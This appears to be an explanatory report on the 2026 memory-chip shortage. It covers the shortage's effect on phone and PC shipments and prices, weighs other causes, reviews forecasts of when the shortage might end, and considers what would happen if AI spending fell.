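Console hardware stays the same, so comparing prices over time requires no statistical adjustment. US list prices for consoles rose 11% to 33% in 2026.

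Higher prices have more than made up for the revenue lost to lower shipments. IDC expects phone revenue of $650 billion in 2027, 1.9% more than in 2026 and about 13% more than in 2025, from a quarter fewer phones. In March, Ubrani and Reith (2026) forecast that the PC market's value would grow by 1.6% in 2026, to $274 billion.

### Other reasons for the fall

Phone and PC shipments would probably have fallen a little in 2026 even without a severe memory shortage. In November 2025, IDC expected a 0.9% fall for phones and a 2.4% fall for PCs, and those forecasts already allowed for some increase in memory prices. IDC now expects both to fall by about 14%, so most of the decline comes from things it didn't foresee in November, the largest of which is the memory shortage.

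US tariffs are a poor explanation for the worldwide fall. In May, IDC forecast that phone shipments would fall by only 6.3% in North America, compared with 19% in Central and Eastern Europe and 23% in the Middle East and Africa. The US Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs in February, and the government replaced them with a 10% tariff that it was trying to raise to 15%. These changes created uncertainty for makers and may have raised American prices.

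The war in the Middle East could account for some of that difference, because it disrupted shipping from Asia and raised freight costs. But IDC seems to have considered its effect small. Its first forecast to include the war was only one percentage point lower than the previous one, and part of that drop was due to memory.

Other parts also became scarce or expensive. Intel acknowledged in late 2025 that it couldn't make enough of some PC processors (CPUs), which would have limited PC production. But phones don't use those processors, and phone shipments fell slightly more than PC shipments in the third quarter. A processor shortage might explain why a particular laptop was hard to find, but not why both markets shrank together.

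Companies and households replaced old PCs that couldn't run Windows 11 because support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025. IDC found that these purchases were still helping sales in the first quarter of 2026. Most of those buyers won't need another PC for several years, so some of the fall in PC sales would have happened even without the memory shortage. That may be why IDC's November 2025 forecast showed a larger decline for PCs than for phones.

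People are also keeping their devices for longer, partly because of the shortage. IDC says many phone buyers are holding on to their current phones because of higher prices. Treating longer replacement cycles and memory costs as separate causes would therefore count some lost sales twice. Inflation and weak currencies have also reduced what people can afford, especially in poorer countries.

One way to separate memory from these other causes is to compare devices that depend on it to different degrees. Shipments of phones under $100, for which memory makes up the largest share of the cost, fell by almost 60% in the second quarter. However, inflation also hurts the buyers of those phones most. IDC forecast in the spring that tablet shipments would fall by 8.6% in 2026, less than PC shipments, because memory makes up a smaller part of a tablet's cost. This is weaker evidence because IDC assumed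 the effect when it made the forecast.

### When the shortage might end

Forecasters have repeatedly moved the expected end of the shortage further away.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | What it expected |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | December 2025 | Shortage could last well into 2027 |
| IDC | February 2026 | Memory prices stable by mid-2027 |
| Counterpoint | August 2026 | Tight supply possible until the second half of 2027 |
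| IDC | August 2026 | Memory supply stable in 2028 |
| IDC | December 2026 | Some relief in the second half of 2028 |
| SK Hynix, reported by Hetzscholdt | November 2026 | Shortage until 2030 |

These dates don't all describe the same thing. Memory prices can stop rising long before they fall, and a phone maker that gets enough chips may still pay several times the 2025 price for them. TrendForce suggests that older phone memory could get cheaper earlier in 2027 than it had thought, but the general shortage could still last until 2028.

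For its latest date, IDC assumes that Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Chinese makers such as CXMT will expand their capacity in 2028. It expects much of the new memory to go to AI and server customers first, because they are more profitable. Brecher expects device prices to peak in the second quarter of 2028 and then fall slowly. PC prices would fall by a few per cent in the second half of that year, after rising 15.7% in 2027. IDC doesn't expect prices to return to 2025 levels within its forecast period.

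The evidence for 2030 is weaker. Gangwar mentions unnamed industry sources who think the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030. Hetzscholdt's report, which the AI model Claude wrote, attributes the 2030 date to SK Hynix. For the shortage to last that long, demand from data centres would have to keep growing about as fast as the new factories add supply. SK Hynix is well placed to know its customers' plans, but it also benefits when they expect a long shortage, because they are then more willing to sign long-term agreements at high prices.

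### What would happen if AI spending fell

Analysts cited by Hunt (2026) in *Think PC prices are bad now?* say PC sales wouldn't rebound even if AI demand cooled. They may well be right about PCs, but memory prices could still fall sharply.

IDC estimates that AI customers have secured about half of the available memory capacity through long-term agreements and orders. If those customers cut their purchases by a fifth and suppliers kept output the same, everyone else could buy a fifth more. Prices would probably drop quickly, as they did after the pandemic, first on the spot market and then in new contracts.

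Some of the memory would take longer to reach consumer devices. AI companies with long-term agreements might have to keep buying for a while, or pay to get out of them. Suppliers would need months to move wafers from HBM to phone and laptop memory, and they couldn't put finished HBM stacks into those devices.

Shop prices would fall later than memory prices, because makers would first have to sell devices that contain expensive chips. Many people who bought a PC early in 2026 to avoid the price rises wouldn't want another one yet. If the fall in AI spending also hurt share prices and employment, some people who needed a new computer would delay buying one.

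Memory makers would also respond, perhaps by cutting production, as they did in 2022 and 2023, or by delaying the factories due to open in 2028. Consumers might then get a year or two of cheaper memory, followed by another shortage when demand recovered.
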